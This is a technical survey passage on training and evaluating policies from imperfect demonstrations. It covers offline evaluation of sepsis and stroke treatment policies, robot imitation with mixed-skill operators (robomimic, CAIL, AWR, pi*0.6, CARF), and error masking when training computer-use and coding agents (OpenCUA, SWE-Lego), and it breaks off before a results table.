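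Grading a policy by how often it agrees with the doctors has the faults of match scoring. In the example above, a policy that never gives the drug agrees with the doctors on 72% of patients and would have 16.4% mortality, while one that always gives it agrees on only 28% but would have 12% mortality. A perfect copy of the doctors would get the top grade but have the same 14.3% mortality as they do, so agreement cannot show whether a policy improves on theirs.

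A second approach is to check whether patients did better when their doctors happened to agree with the policy, as in the AI Clinician's finding about mortality. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026) uses a version of this, correlating each patient's agreement score with death and pain. This approach takes outcomes into account, but Gottesman and colleagues showed that it can mislead. They plotted mortality against the gap between the dose given and the dose recommended, and got a U-shaped curve with the fewest deaths where the gap was zero. They got similar curves for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone.

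The reason is that most doses are small and a few are very large, so four of the five dose levels are close to zero on the scale of the graph. Unless the policy recommends the highest level, the gap is roughly the dose that the patient received. Sicker patients receive larger doses, so the curve mostly shows that sicker patients die more often.

Agreement with doctors' choices is more useful as a constraint on a policy than as a measure of its quality. Staying close to those choices keeps more patients in the estimate and reduces reliance on guesses about rare treatments. A policy can also offer several acceptable treatments instead of one, which gives more patients a non-zero weight and leaves the final choice to the doctor.

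### Why recommendations and advertisements are easier

A website that chooses which advertisement to show has a similar problem. Its log records who visited, which advertisement they saw and whether they clicked, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. Researchers call this logged bandit feedback, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, because a gambler who plays one machine doesn't learn what the others would have paid. *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) introduced a method for training policies on such logs.

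The site can choose advertisements at random, using probabilities it computes and records. Researchers can read these probabilities from the log, whereas they have to estimate the doctors' probabilities. Hidden confounding is also not a concern if the log keeps all the information used to make the choice. Each visit usually involves one decision instead of ten or more. If the site showed an advertisement 10% of the time and a new policy would always show it, about 1,000 of 10,000 visits match the new policy, and each gets a weight of 10.

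Rare choices still cause trouble. A click on an advertisement that had a probability of 0.001 counts as 1,000 clicks, and a program that searches through many policies is likely to find one that owes its score to a few lucky clicks. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore limit the largest weights and penalise uncertainty. As *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2018) summarises the method, training minimises

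R̂ + λ × √(V̂ / n)

where R̂ is the policy's estimated loss, V̂ is the variance of the weighted results, n is the number of records and λ sets the size of the penalty. The square root is the standard error of the estimate. With λ = 1, a policy with an estimated click rate of 6.0% and a standard error of 1.5 points counts as 4.5%. It loses to one with a click rate of 5.0% and a standard error of 0.2 points, which counts as 4.8%.

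These advantages disappear if the site always shows the advertisement it predicts will do best, because every alternative then has a probability of zero. A randomised medical trial has the same advantages as the site's random choices, because the probabilities are known and how ill a patient looks does not affect which treatment they get.

### What studies in 2025 and 2026 found

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, learned a rule for when to add vasopressin as a second vasopressor. They trained it on 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and tested it on the records of 10,217 patients at 227 others. The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of the test patients, whereas doctors gave it to 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death were 19% lower when care matched the rule.

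The researchers ran several checks, and some suggest that this result is fragile. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps instead of one-hour steps, or when they weighted the parts of the reward equally. They also calculated that an unrecorded variable could explain the whole association if it were linked to both matching the rule and death by a factor of about 1.46 each. An unrecorded variable could plausibly be that strongly linked to both, because the data omit the source of the infection and how soon doctors brought it under control. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

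*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) examines how an apparent gain can arise from differences in severity alone, in a study of drugs to prevent clots in 44,894 Korean stroke patients. Although each patient had only two decision points, importance sampling left an effective sample of about 94 patients (0.21%). Rhee relied instead on fitted Q-evaluation, which trains a model to predict the outcome if a given policy made all the remaining decisions. This method uses every record, but its estimates are only as accurate as the model's predictions.

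The reward was based mainly on disability after three months. When it also penalised early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 (p = 0.0002), or about 6% of one point on the seven-level disability scale. Rhee then used a second model to predict each patient's results from their condition before treatment, and subtracted the predictions from the actual results. This reduced the gain to 0.0025, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. With disability after one year as the outcome, the same adjustment reduced the gain from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

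In principle, the subtraction should shift the value of both policies equally, because it changes each patient's score by an amount fixed before treatment. The gain nevertheless disappeared, which suggests that the original estimate reflected differences in severity rather than an effect of treatment. Rhee estimates that the subtraction could also have hidden up to 27% of a real benefit, which is too little to account for the drop. The null result may not apply elsewhere, because doctors in these hospitals already followed guidelines closely, leaving little room for improvement.

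The correction also nearly eliminated the tendency for hospitals whose doctors agreed less with the policy to seem to have more to gain from it. Across 20 hospitals, the correlation between agreement and apparent gain went from −0.495 to −0.026.

Rhee proposes a six-step checklist based on pitfalls that Gottesman and others described in their 2019 guidelines. One step requires an effective sample of at least 10% of the records. The earlier sepsis test fell short of this, with 25 of 3,855 patients, or 0.6%. Another step requires fitted Q-evaluation. The AI Clinician paper doesn't report one, and neither does *Deep reinforcement learning extracts the optimal sepsis treatment policy from treatment records*, a 2024 study that estimated up to 10% higher survival. Their gains have therefore not passed this check, though that doesn't show that their policies are bad.

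*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) also uses old records to evaluate language models that propose sepsis treatments. Its Boston test set has 500 patients. It trains the models that grade the policy separately from the one that helps choose treatments. This makes it harder for a policy to score well by exploiting errors in its own grader, but it can't supply facts missing from the records.

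None of these studies treated patients according to a learned policy. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* showed people the AI Clinician's suggestions in 24 patient scenarios, but it measured how the suggestions affected prescribing, not survival.

Randomised trials have tested something close to the AI Clinician's average advice, which was to give less fluid and more vasopressor. A large trial of restricting fluids in early septic shock stopped for futility after finding no reduction in deaths, and another in intensive care found no difference in mortality at 90 days. The combined evidence is still too imprecise to rule out an important benefit or harm. These trials also applied one strategy to everyone, whereas the AI Clinician varies doses by patient, so they don't refute it. But they don't support the idea that a general shift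 from fluids to vasopressors could halve mortality.

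## Robot demonstrations from operators of unequal skill

Researchers can test a robot policy by running it, whereas hospital researchers can't safely run an unproven treatment policy. Robotics therefore has direct measurements of how much poor demonstrations harm a policy trained to imitate them, and of how well the remedies work. The flaws are often a matter of degree, because a clumsy operator may still finish the task, but slowly and after several fumbles.

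### The robomimic datasets

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021) released the robomimic demonstrations in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*. Researchers still use them to test new methods. *RoMAN-Flow* (2026), for example, uses the recordings from operators of mixed skill.

The operators steered simulated robot arms with a smartphone while watching a video feed. The tasks included lifting a cube (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a square nut onto a peg (Square). For the proficient dataset, one experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations per task. For the mixed dataset, six operators each recorded 50 per task. Mandlekar and colleagues classed two of the six as "better" (experienced), two as "okay" (adequate) and two as "worse" (inexperienced). The length of the demonstrations fits this grading, with the three groups averaging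 185, 265 and 357 steps on Square, or about 9, 13 and 18 seconds.

A third dataset came from a reinforcement-learning agent. The researchers saved copies of the agent at regular points in its training and recorded 300 runs from each. Most copies never succeeded, but the last few succeeded 70% to 80% of the time.

The study compared cloning with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from a fixed log and its rewards without new trials. The offline methods in the table below, BCQ and CQL, train a Q-function, which estimates the future reward from taking a given action in a given situation. The policy then favours actions with high estimates. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. "Cloning with memory" uses a network that uses recent steps as well as the current one.

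| Task and source of data | Cloning (%) | Cloning with memory (%) | BCQ (%) | CQL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, machine | 65.3 | 70.7 | 91.3 | 64.0 |
| Can, machine | 64.7 | 68.7 | 75.3 | 1.3 |
| Can, proficient operator | 95.3 | 100.0 | 88.7 | 38.0 |
| Can, mixed operators | 86.0 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 22.0 |
| Square, proficient operator | 78.7 | 84.0 | 50.0 | 5.3 |
| Square, mixed operators | 52.7 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 0.7 |

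BCQ outperformed cloning on the machine-generated data but did worse than cloning on every human dataset in the table. CQL did even worse, though Mandlekar and colleagues tuned it mainly on the machine-generated Lift data, so its scores may understate its ability. Plain cloning scored 26 points lower on Square with data from mixed operators, even though that dataset has 100 more demonstrations.

These figures overstate every method's performance, because each is the best success rate of any version of the policy saved during training. A developer without a simulator would have to choose a version some other way, and the cloning loss is a very poor guide. In one test on Square, the version with the lowest loss on held-out demonstrations succeeded 2.7% of the time, compared with 80.7% for the best version.

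### Do the worse operators' demonstrations hurt?

Mandlekar and colleagues also trained on subsets of the mixed data. With only the 100 demonstrations from the better operators, plain cloning succeeded on Square 58.7% of the time. Adding the 100 from the worse operators lowered its success rate to 46.7%. For cloning with memory, the same addition raised the success rate from 66.0% to 73.3%. A network with memory of recent steps may better identify which operator's style it is following, reducing interference between the two styles, but the study did not test this explanation.

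Adding the worse demonstrations helped when the policy received the exact position of every object. When the policy worked from camera images, adding them slightly lowered the success rate of cloning with memory, from 60.0% to 57.3%. Demonstration quality mattered in both cases. With exact positions, 200 demonstrations from the proficient operator gave a success rate of 84.0%, about ten points higher than any mixture of 200 from the six operators.

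### Why offline reinforcement learning did badly on human data

BCQ generates candidate actions that resemble those in the log and uses its Q-function to pick one. Mandlekar and colleagues gave it the same kind of action generator that plain cloning used, so the two differed at test time only in how they picked: BCQ used the Q-function, and cloning picked at random. On the Can task with the proficient operator's data, cloning succeeded 95.3% of the time and this version of BCQ 32.0%, so picking with the Q-function led to worse actions than picking at random.

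One likely reason is that the action with the highest of many noisy value estimates tends to be one whose value the Q-function overestimates. Another is that people act on things the current observation leaves out, such as what they have just tried, which makes the value of an action harder to estimate.

Results were even less encouraging when half the demonstrations were deliberate failures. From each of 100 starting positions, one operator recorded a success and a failure in which the robot tossed the can out of the workspace. BCQ scored 44.7% and CQL 6.0%, against 70.0% for cloning with memory, which had no information about which runs had failed. IRIS, which combines memory with value estimates, scored highest at 75.3%. But cloning with memory is nearly perfect when trained on 100 good demonstrations of this task, so deleting the failures and cloning the successes would probably have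 beaten all four results.

In theory, value estimates should help with such logs. Suppose one operator grasps the nut well but fumbles the insertion, and another does the reverse. A clone mixes good and bad versions of both stages, whereas a policy with accurate value estimates can combine the first operator's grasp with the second's insertion. In *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022) identified cases that favour offline reinforcement learning. These include long tasks in which many actions are acceptable at most moments and only a few moments require precision. The Square task seems to fit that description, so the problem in robomimic was probably inaccurate value estimates.

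### How weights change a clone

A gentler option is to keep cloning but use the weighted loss from the opening section, so that better records count for more. A flexible enough model minimises that loss by choosing each action in proportion to the total weight behind it. Let μ(a | s) be the share of visits to situation s on which the operators chose action a, and w(s, a) the average weight of those records. Then

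π(a | s) = μ(a | s) × w(s, a) / Σ μ(b | s) × w(s, b)

where the sum runs over all the actions b in the log for that situation. If half the records show a careful insertion with weight 3 and half show a hurried one with weight 1, the policy inserts carefully 75% of the time.

When demonstrations are weighted by operator skill, only the relative weights within a situation affect what the policy learns to do there. Suppose the worse operators sometimes drop a nut on its edge and the better ones never do. All the records of that situation come from the worse operators, so their low weights cancel out and the policy copies their recovery in full. Down-weighting a poor operator therefore does nothing to correct the policy in situations that only that operator reached. However, a small model that can't fit all the data will still fit the heavily weighted situations more closely.

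### Confidence scores on part of the log

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, take the weights from confidence scores. They assume that a share α of the steps comes from an optimal policy and the rest from worse ones. The confidence r of a step is the probability that it came from the optimal policy. By Bayes' rule, giving each step the weight

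w = r / α

turns the mixed log into a sample of optimal behaviour. If a third of the log is optimal, a step with confidence 0.8 gets a weight of 2.4 and a step with confidence 0.1 gets 0.3. The weights average 1.

Scoring every step would take a lot of work, so one of their two methods, 2IWIL, needs scores for only a small part of the log. It trains a classifier on the scored and unscored steps together, then uses the classifier to score the rest. Their other method, IC-GAIL, uses no classifier. It mixes the learner's behaviour with the non-optimal part of the log and trains the learner until the mixture resembles the whole log, which can happen only if the learner has matched the optimal part.

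Both methods use the scores in adversarial imitation instead of plain cloning. A second network learns to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, and the learner earns reward when that network classifies its behaviour as a demonstration. This requires many trial runs, which are easier to do in a simulator than on a real robot.

Wu and colleagues tested the methods on simulated walking robots and similar tasks. A third of the data came from an optimal policy and the rest from two half-trained ones, and 20% of the steps had confidence scores. On a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 1 is optimal, IC-GAIL came close to 1 on four tasks. Both methods clearly beat adversarial imitation that used the same data without the scores. Training on only the scored 20%, weighted by confidence, also did worse, reaching about 0.2 on one walking task and at least 0.4 on the others.

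The scores came from a classifier the researchers trained in advance, not from people. Adding random noise to the scores did little harm. But human scorers may make systematic errors, such as preferring movements that look smooth, and adding random noise doesn't show how much harm those errors would do.

### Learning the weights from a few rankings

People often find it easier to say which of two attempts was better than to put a number on either. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, use such rankings to learn the weights. Their method, CAIL, has an inner loss, which measures how well the learner imitates the weighted demonstrations, and an outer loss, which measures how well the result agrees with the rankings. Each round has three steps:

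1. Make a trial update of the learner with the current weights.
2. Change the weights in the direction that would lower the outer loss after that update.
3. Discard the trial update and make a real one with the new weights.

In Zhang and colleagues' implementation, the learner also infers a reward function from the demonstrations. The outer loss rises when this function gives a higher total reward to the worse of two ranked trajectories. A step gains weight if imitating it more would help the reward function rank the trajectories correctly. They prove that the outer loss never rises from one round to the next if the updates are small enough and lowering each of the two losses requires similar changes to the learner.

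They ranked only 5% of the trajectories, which on Reacher, a task with a simple simulated arm, meant 10 of 200. CAIL had the highest average return in all four main experiments, but its lead was not always secure:

| Task | Closest competitor | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Reacher, simulated arm | T-REX | 0.000005 |
| Ant, simulated walking robot | 2IWIL | 0.14 |
| Moving a bottle, simulated arm | 2IWIL | 0.097 |
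| Moving a bottle, real arm | AIRL (unweighted) | 0.021 |

In two of the four comparisons, the difference could easily be due to chance. When the researchers removed all the optimal demonstrations from Ant, CAIL's lead over 2IWIL was statistically significant (p = 0.0067). The comparison somewhat disadvantages 2IWIL, which needs confidence scores. The researchers derived evenly spaced scores from the rankings, so the gap between first and second place counted the same as the gap between any other adjacent ranks.

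### When the poor demonstrations are the majority

Some methods estimate confidence from the log itself, without labels. BCND, a weighted cloning method from 2021, uses the learned policy's own action probabilities as confidence weights. *Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Wang, Du and Xu, 2023) describes the danger that, if poor demonstrations form the largest group, the policy learns to assign high probability to their actions and so gives them more weight.

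This can happen quickly. Suppose operators choose a poor action 70% of the time and a good one 30% of the time, and the first clone does the same. Weighting each record by the clone's probability gives the poor action 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and the good one 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the second clone chooses the poor action 84% of the time. After another round, the figure is 93%. If the good action had been more common, the same procedure would have made the poor one rarer. Like the low-temperature vote in the opening section, it favours the most common action, so it fails when that action is poor.

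Wang and colleagues warn that when a log contains many poor demonstrations, confidence estimates can also collapse in other methods that rely on the learner's own state of training. Their alternative assumes that part of the log resembles the learner's current behaviour and steers the learner towards the rest. The learner performs poorly early in training, so the rest should be the skilled part. This method does not have to treat the most common behaviour as correct, but it relies on the learner's early mistakes resembling the operators' mistakes.

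A few scores or rankings from outside the log are very useful because they are the only part of the data that doesn't depend on which behaviour is most common.

### Learning a reward from rankings

Weighting can change how often a policy uses each recorded action, but it can't introduce an action that nobody recorded. Brown, Goo and colleagues introduced T-REX in 2019 with the aim of exceeding the best demonstrator. It uses ranked demonstrations to learn a reward function, then trains a new policy by reinforcement learning to maximise that reward. If R(τ) is the total learned reward of trajectory τ, the model treats the probability that τ₂ ranks above τ₁ as

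exp R(τ₂) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂))

T-REX trains a reward function to make the observed rankings likely. Suppose three recordings show a robot walking one, two and three metres, ranked in that order from worst to best. A reward for distance fits this ranking, and a policy that maximises it may walk ten metres. Wang and colleagues point out that T-REX needs accurate rankings but does not need optimal demonstrations.

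Several reward functions can explain the same ranking. If the robot also leaned further forward in each higher-ranked recording, a reward for leaning fits the ranking too, but maximising it makes the robot fall over. More rankings, covering more varied behaviour, help rule out such rewards. In the CAIL experiments, T-REX had only the same small set of rankings as CAIL, which Zhang and colleagues suggest was too small to learn a reward that holds across situations.

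### Weights from the advantage

A third source of weights is the advantage, which is how much better an action turns out than the average in the same situation. Here the developer wants a policy with a high average advantage A that also stays close to the operators' behaviour μ. For one situation, this means maximising

Σ π(a) × A(a) − β × Σ π(a) × log(π(a) / μ(a))

The second sum is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from the log, and β sets the price of moving. Setting the derivative to zero for each action, with the probabilities constrained to add up to 1, gives

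π(a) ∝ μ(a) × exp(A(a) / β)

Weighted cloning produces this result if each record has the weight exp(A / β), where A is the advantage and β is a temperature. This method is called advantage-weighted regression (AWR). At a high temperature the weights are nearly equal, so the result is close to a plain clone. As the temperature falls, the best-rated action gets more of the weight. Wang and colleagues mention a later result that the ideal value of the confidence scores above, in adversarial imitation, is also proportional to the exponential of the advantage.

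Suppose a robot holds a square nut just above its peg, and the log contains 100 such moments. Operators pushed straight down in 60 of them, realigned the nut first in 30, and put it down to grasp it again in 10. The true success rates of these actions are 50%, 80% and 60%. The average over the 100 moments is 60%, so the actions' advantages are −0.1, +0.2 and 0.

| Temperature β | Push (%) | Realign (%) | Regrasp (%) | Success (%) |
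|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high (plain clone) | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 54 | 36 | 10 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 28 | 64 | 8 | 70 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 98.9 | 0.6 | 80 |

Lower is always better here, but only because the advantages are exact. In reality the developer has to estimate them. Suppose that the ten regrasps happened to succeed nine times, which has about a one-in-twenty chance. The estimated success rate of regrasping is then 90%, and it looks like the best action:

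| Temperature β | Push (%) | Realign (%) | Regrasp (%) | True success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 35 | 13 | 62 |
| 0.2 | 22 | 50 | 28 | 68 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 29 | 71 | 66 |
| Close to 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 60 |

A moderate temperature is now best, and the lowest eliminates the entire gain. The frequencies in the log act as a safeguard, because an action that operators rarely chose needs strong evidence to dominate. The right temperature depends on how much the developer can trust the estimates, which the developer can't determine from the log alone.

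### π∗0.6: training on good and bad actions with a label

At a low temperature, AWR gives most of the log almost no weight. In the first table, the 60 records of pushing have a combined 0.5% of the weight at β = 0.05. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) object to this waste in *π∗0.6* and use conditioning instead. Their model, from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a two-armed robot. Their training method, Recap, uses demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from operators who take over during an attempt.

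People first mark each attempt as a success or a failure. A separate value model then learns to predict, from the images and the instruction, how many steps remain until success. Each step lowers the score by one point and a failed attempt receives a large extra penalty, so states that lead to failure get very low values. The advantage of a stretch of movement is how much it reduces the predicted number of remaining steps, minus the number of steps it takes. For example, if the prediction falls from 400 to 320 over 50 steps, the advantage is 80 − 50 = +30. If it falls only to 380, the advantage is 20 − 50 = −30.

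A threshold for each task converts this number into a text label in the policy's input, either "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative". The policy trains on every movement, but the label is sometimes left out so that it also learns how operators and earlier policies behave overall. During use, the label is always positive. The difference between the policy's predictions with and without the label can be amplified, but Amin and colleagues prefer to adjust the threshold because strong amplification can make the robot's movements aggressive.

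They label every correction "positive", whatever the value model predicts. They justify this by assuming that experts correct well, but acknowledge that taking over disrupts the task and that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality. The policy therefore learns to treat clumsy corrections as good ones. As with NAVSIM's forgiven labels, a correction's label doesn't depend on how well the action turned out.

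Luck can also affect the labels, as in the gambling problem from the opening section. A poor grip that happened to hold may be labelled positive. In the nut example, labelling each attempt by whether it succeeded would produce a policy that pushes 50% of the time, realigns 40% and regrasps 10%. It would succeed 63% of the time, barely better than the clone. Labelling each action by its average result would produce a policy that succeeds 80% of the time. Recap's labels fall between these two, because the value model averages over many runs but the advantage also depends on what happened in the run being labelled.

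### What the robot gained

Amin and colleagues tested the method on folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The full method more than doubled successful completions per hour on espresso and on a varied set of laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model fine-tuned only on demonstrations. The success rate exceeded 90% on every task except the varied laundry.

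In folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without corrections raised completions per hour by 50%. Each round of box assembly used 600 attempts without corrections and 360 with them. Completions per hour fell after the first round, then rose to twice the starting level after the second. In another test, the original policy often folded a shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts without corrections, the robot folded it correctly 97% of the time.

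These gains come from the method and the new data together. To separate them, Amin and colleagues trained AWR on the same robot data for T-shirts and shorts. AWR reached a reasonable success rate but worked more slowly and completed far fewer tasks per hour. This is fairly good evidence that labels work better than weights, though it covers a single task, and AWR started from a version of the model whose earlier training had not used advantages. The main comparisons also leave out the simplest remedy, a clone trained only on the successful attempts. Robomimic's paired demonstrations suggest that such a clone could be a strong competitor.

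### CARF: pushing the policy away from failure

Conditioning teaches a policy what bad actions look like but doesn't directly penalise it for producing them. *CARF* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2026) adds such a penalty. It divides failed runs into segments that made progress, caused the failure, or are unclear. The policy imitates the first group, moves away from the second and ignores the third.

Zhao and colleagues sort segments of failed demonstrations with a network trained to predict progress scores. To create the training data, they split each successful demonstration into subtasks at the points where the gripper opens or closes, and assign a score that rises towards the end of each subtask. They also make artificial failures by changing the gripper's state at random moments, and set the score to zero from then on. They then score each 16-step segment of a real failed run by the change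 in predicted progress from its first step to its last.

The obvious way to push a policy away from bad actions is to give them a negative weight, but this makes training unstable. The loss can fall without limit as the policy gets ever worse at predicting those actions, and training can neglect everything else. CARF therefore limits the push:

L = L_success + 0.05 × L_progress + 0.01 × max(0, c − L_failure)

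Each L on the right is the policy's average error in predicting the recorded actions of one group. In the last term, c is the current value of L_progress, which training treats as a constant. Once the policy predicts the failure segments less accurately than the progress segments, that term is zero and no longer affects training.

Zhao and colleagues ran each policy 100 times on each simulated task and 20 times on each real one:

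| Task | Successful / failed demonstrations | Successes only (%) | All data (%) | CARF (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and lift (simulated) | 200 / 56 | 38 | 32 | 48 |
| Groceries in cupboard (simulated) | 200 / 110 | 23 | 20 | 28 |
| Item in drawer (simulated) | 200 / 68 | 62 | 53 | 69 |
| Mug on rack (real) | 100 / 26 | 50 | 35 | 85 |
| Cooking sequence (real) | 50 / 29 | 55 | 45 | 70 |

On all five tasks, cloning only the successes did better than cloning everything, and CARF did better than both. This consistency is more persuasive than any single result, because the individual gains are uncertain. With 100 runs per policy, chance alone produces differences of about seven points, and the cooking result is only 14 successes out of 20 against 11. The mug result, 17 against 10, is the clearest.

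Labels for whole runs worked less well than labels for segments. Zhao and colleagues also tried steering the policy with a classifier trained to separate successful runs from failed ones, but on every task this did worse than cloning the successful runs. They did not compare CARF with advantage weights or conditioning, so it is unclear whether an explicit push works better than a "negative" label.

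Failed runs contained a lot of partly correct motion. The simulated runs continue after a mistake, so a robot that has missed the block may still make the correct lifting movement with an empty gripper. The scorer gives such segments a value near zero, much as it does for segments in which the robot is still approaching an object, and CARF discards both kinds.

The real operators stopped as soon as they saw that a run was beyond saving, so their failed runs have no such aftermath. This may explain why imitating the progress segments without any push raised success from 50% to 70% on the mug task but made almost no difference on the two simulated tasks in the same test (38% to 39%, and 23% to 21%). On those simulated tasks, the push alone added five and three points. The tasks also differ in other ways, so the explanation is tentative. If it is right, an operator can make a failed demonstration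 more useful by ending it promptly.

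## Computer-use and coding agents trained on runs that contain failed steps

Agents that operate computers or repair software often make mistakes before they succeed. They open the wrong menu or mistype a command, see what happened and try something else. CARF, the robot method in the previous section, pushes a policy away from recorded failures. Several developers of language-model agents instead use loss masking, which keeps the failed step in the transcript but does not train the model to produce it.

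### Two practices called masking

A language-model agent works from a transcript of the task, its own actions and the environment's replies, such as screenshots or terminal output. It writes each action as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Let hₜ be the transcript before step t and aₜ the action at that step. Ouyang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *RS-Claw-Evolution*, train their agents to minimise

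L(π) = −Σ mₜ × log π(aₜ | hₜ)

where log π(aₜ | hₜ) adds up the log-probabilities of the action's tokens. The mask mₜ is 0 if the action failed and 1 otherwise.

Developers use the word "masking" for two practices. The first is to leave the environment's output out of the loss. The formula above already does this because it sums only over actions. An agent never has to write the terminal's replies, and a model trained to predict them could start inventing the results of its commands. This practice requires no judgement about quality, since it depends only on whether the agent or the environment produced the text.

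The second practice, error masking, uses mₜ in the formula to leave out the agent's own failed actions. It requires a way to decide which actions failed.

Suppose an agent types "pyhton test.py", the terminal prints "command not found", and the agent types "python test.py". With error masking, the model trains on the second command but not the first, so it learns how to respond to the error without learning to make the typo. If the developer deleted the typo and the error message, the model would still learn the correct command, but it would not see an example of recovering from the error.

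Masking only stops the model from being trained to imitate a bad action, whereas CARF's penalty trains the model to avoid it. If some agents looked for a file in the wrong folder and others looked in the right one, masking the errors leaves only the good examples, so the trained model looks in the right folder. But if every agent looked in the wrong folder first, masking removes every example of what to do at that point, and the model does what it would have done before training.

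### Why OpenCUA let its annotators make mistakes

For OpenCUA, the project that also produced AgentNetBench, Wang and colleagues recorded 22,625 tasks that people carried out on their own computers. Earlier projects had asked annotators for error-free demonstrations. Wang and colleagues dropped this requirement because they believe that flawless demonstrations limit a model's ability to detect and recover from errors. Dropping it also let annotators work naturally, which made it easier to collect a lot of data. Reviewers graded each recording on the clarity of its goal, its diversity and its complexity, so a recording with a few wrong clicks could still get a good grade.

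Cloning the recorded actions alone worked badly. A model trained this way on about 27,000 recordings completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, the benchmark of live computer tasks. Wang and colleagues therefore used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to add written reasoning to each step, in three roles:

- The reflector compares the screenshots before and after an action. It also checks the action's code and the reasoning written for it. If the step was correct, the reflector describes what changed on the screen. If the step was wrong or redundant, it explains why, and training ignores that step.
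- The generator writes the reasoning that leads to each action, using the task's goal, the earlier actions and the reflector's comments on them. A red marker and a zoomed-in image help it identify where the person clicked.
- The summariser rewrites vague goals more precisely and scores each recording for efficiency, difficulty and how well it fits the goal.

For example, an annotator asked to insert a five-row table might insert one with four rows, then undo it. The reflector compares the screenshots and marks the insertion as wrong, so the model does not train on it. The reasoning for the next step can mention that the table is a row short, and the model trains on both this reasoning and the undo.

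Wang and colleagues tested the added reasoning by training Qwen2-VL-7B on about 17,000 recordings. The model completed 15.3% of OSWorld tasks when trained with the reflective reasoning, and 11.5% when trained with the shorter reasoning used in an earlier project, Aguvis. They conjecture that the gain comes from better self-correction. But the reflective reasoning also contains more planning and memory, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring wrong steps. Both versions used the same recordings, so the test also can't show whether the annotators' mistakes were useful.

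The trained agents still had trouble with their own mistakes. Raising the step limit from 50 to 100 increased OpenCUA-32B's success rate only from 34.1% to 34.8%. Wang and colleagues explain that most tasks need fewer than 50 steps, and that agents often waste the extra steps by repeating themselves or failing to notice errors.

### How accurate is a reflector?

OpenCUA's method depends on the reflector correctly identifying which steps to ignore. The closest published test is *CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), which measures how well models judge computer-use runs. It used a simplified version of the reflector's instructions with seven other models, none of them Claude, so it tests a similar way of judging steps but doesn't measure the accuracy of OpenCUA's reflector.

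The benchmark has expert labels for 346 steps, 182 good and 164 bad. The annotators chose good steps that were not obvious and bad steps that looked reasonable. They mostly left out redundant steps, which were hard to identify reliably, although OpenCUA's reflector has to find those too.

The team's best method requires a unanimous verdict from several judges. It was correct for 81.7% of the steps it marked good and 85.1% of the steps it marked bad. The team reports that single models did clearly worse.

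These figures depend on the mix of steps, and 47% of the steps in the benchmark are bad. In a log where only 10% are bad, only about 41% of the steps the method flags would really be bad, assuming it gives a verdict on every step and recognises good and bad steps as accurately as in the benchmark. Masking the flagged steps would still reduce the share of bad steps among the training examples from 10% to about 3%, but would also remove about 12% of the good ones. That is probably worthwhile if the log is large, but less so if the lost steps include rare skills.

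### SWE-Lego: finding failed commands by their error messages

Coding agents receive most of their feedback as text, so a program can find many failed actions without a model to judge them. Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Lego*, used this approach to train models to fix bugs in Python projects. They collected runs from a much larger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, and kept those that passed all the tests, along with some partly successful ones. They then searched the terminal output for error-message patterns and masked the actions that had caused the errors.

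They made an exception for errors that come from reproducing a bug or running tests. The invented log below shows why. A user has reported that a program crashes on 29 February, and the agent is trying to fix it.

| Step | Action | Result | Mask without the exception | Mask with the exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opens dates.py in the wrong folder | File not found | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Opens dates.py in the right folder | Code appears | 1 | 1 |
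| 3 | Runs a script with the date 29 February | ValueError | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Edits the leap-year rule | File saved | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Runs the tests | 1 test failed | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | Corrects the edit | File saved | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | Runs the tests again | All tests passed | 1 | 1 |

Step 3 was meant to produce an error, because the error confirms the bug. Step 5 is also good practice, since it shows that the first fix was wrong. Without the exception for such steps, the model would train on the edits but not on the step that reproduced the bug, and it would train on test runs only when the tests passed.

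The models had to learn to reproduce bugs. Early in training, failure to reproduce the bug accounted for 39% of unsuccessful attempts, but it disappeared as a cause after the first pass through the data. However, Tao and colleagues do not test the exception separately in their ablation. Their introduction also lists failing tests among the errors they mask, which contradicts the more detailed description in their methods section.

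This kind of error masking misses step 4, where the edit was wrong but the computer saved it without reporting an error, so the model trains on it. Pattern matching detects only commands that failed, though a reflector might catch ones that worked but were bad ideas.

Tao and colleagues tested the effect of error masking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They trained models of two sizes, with and without a curriculum that starts with easier tasks:

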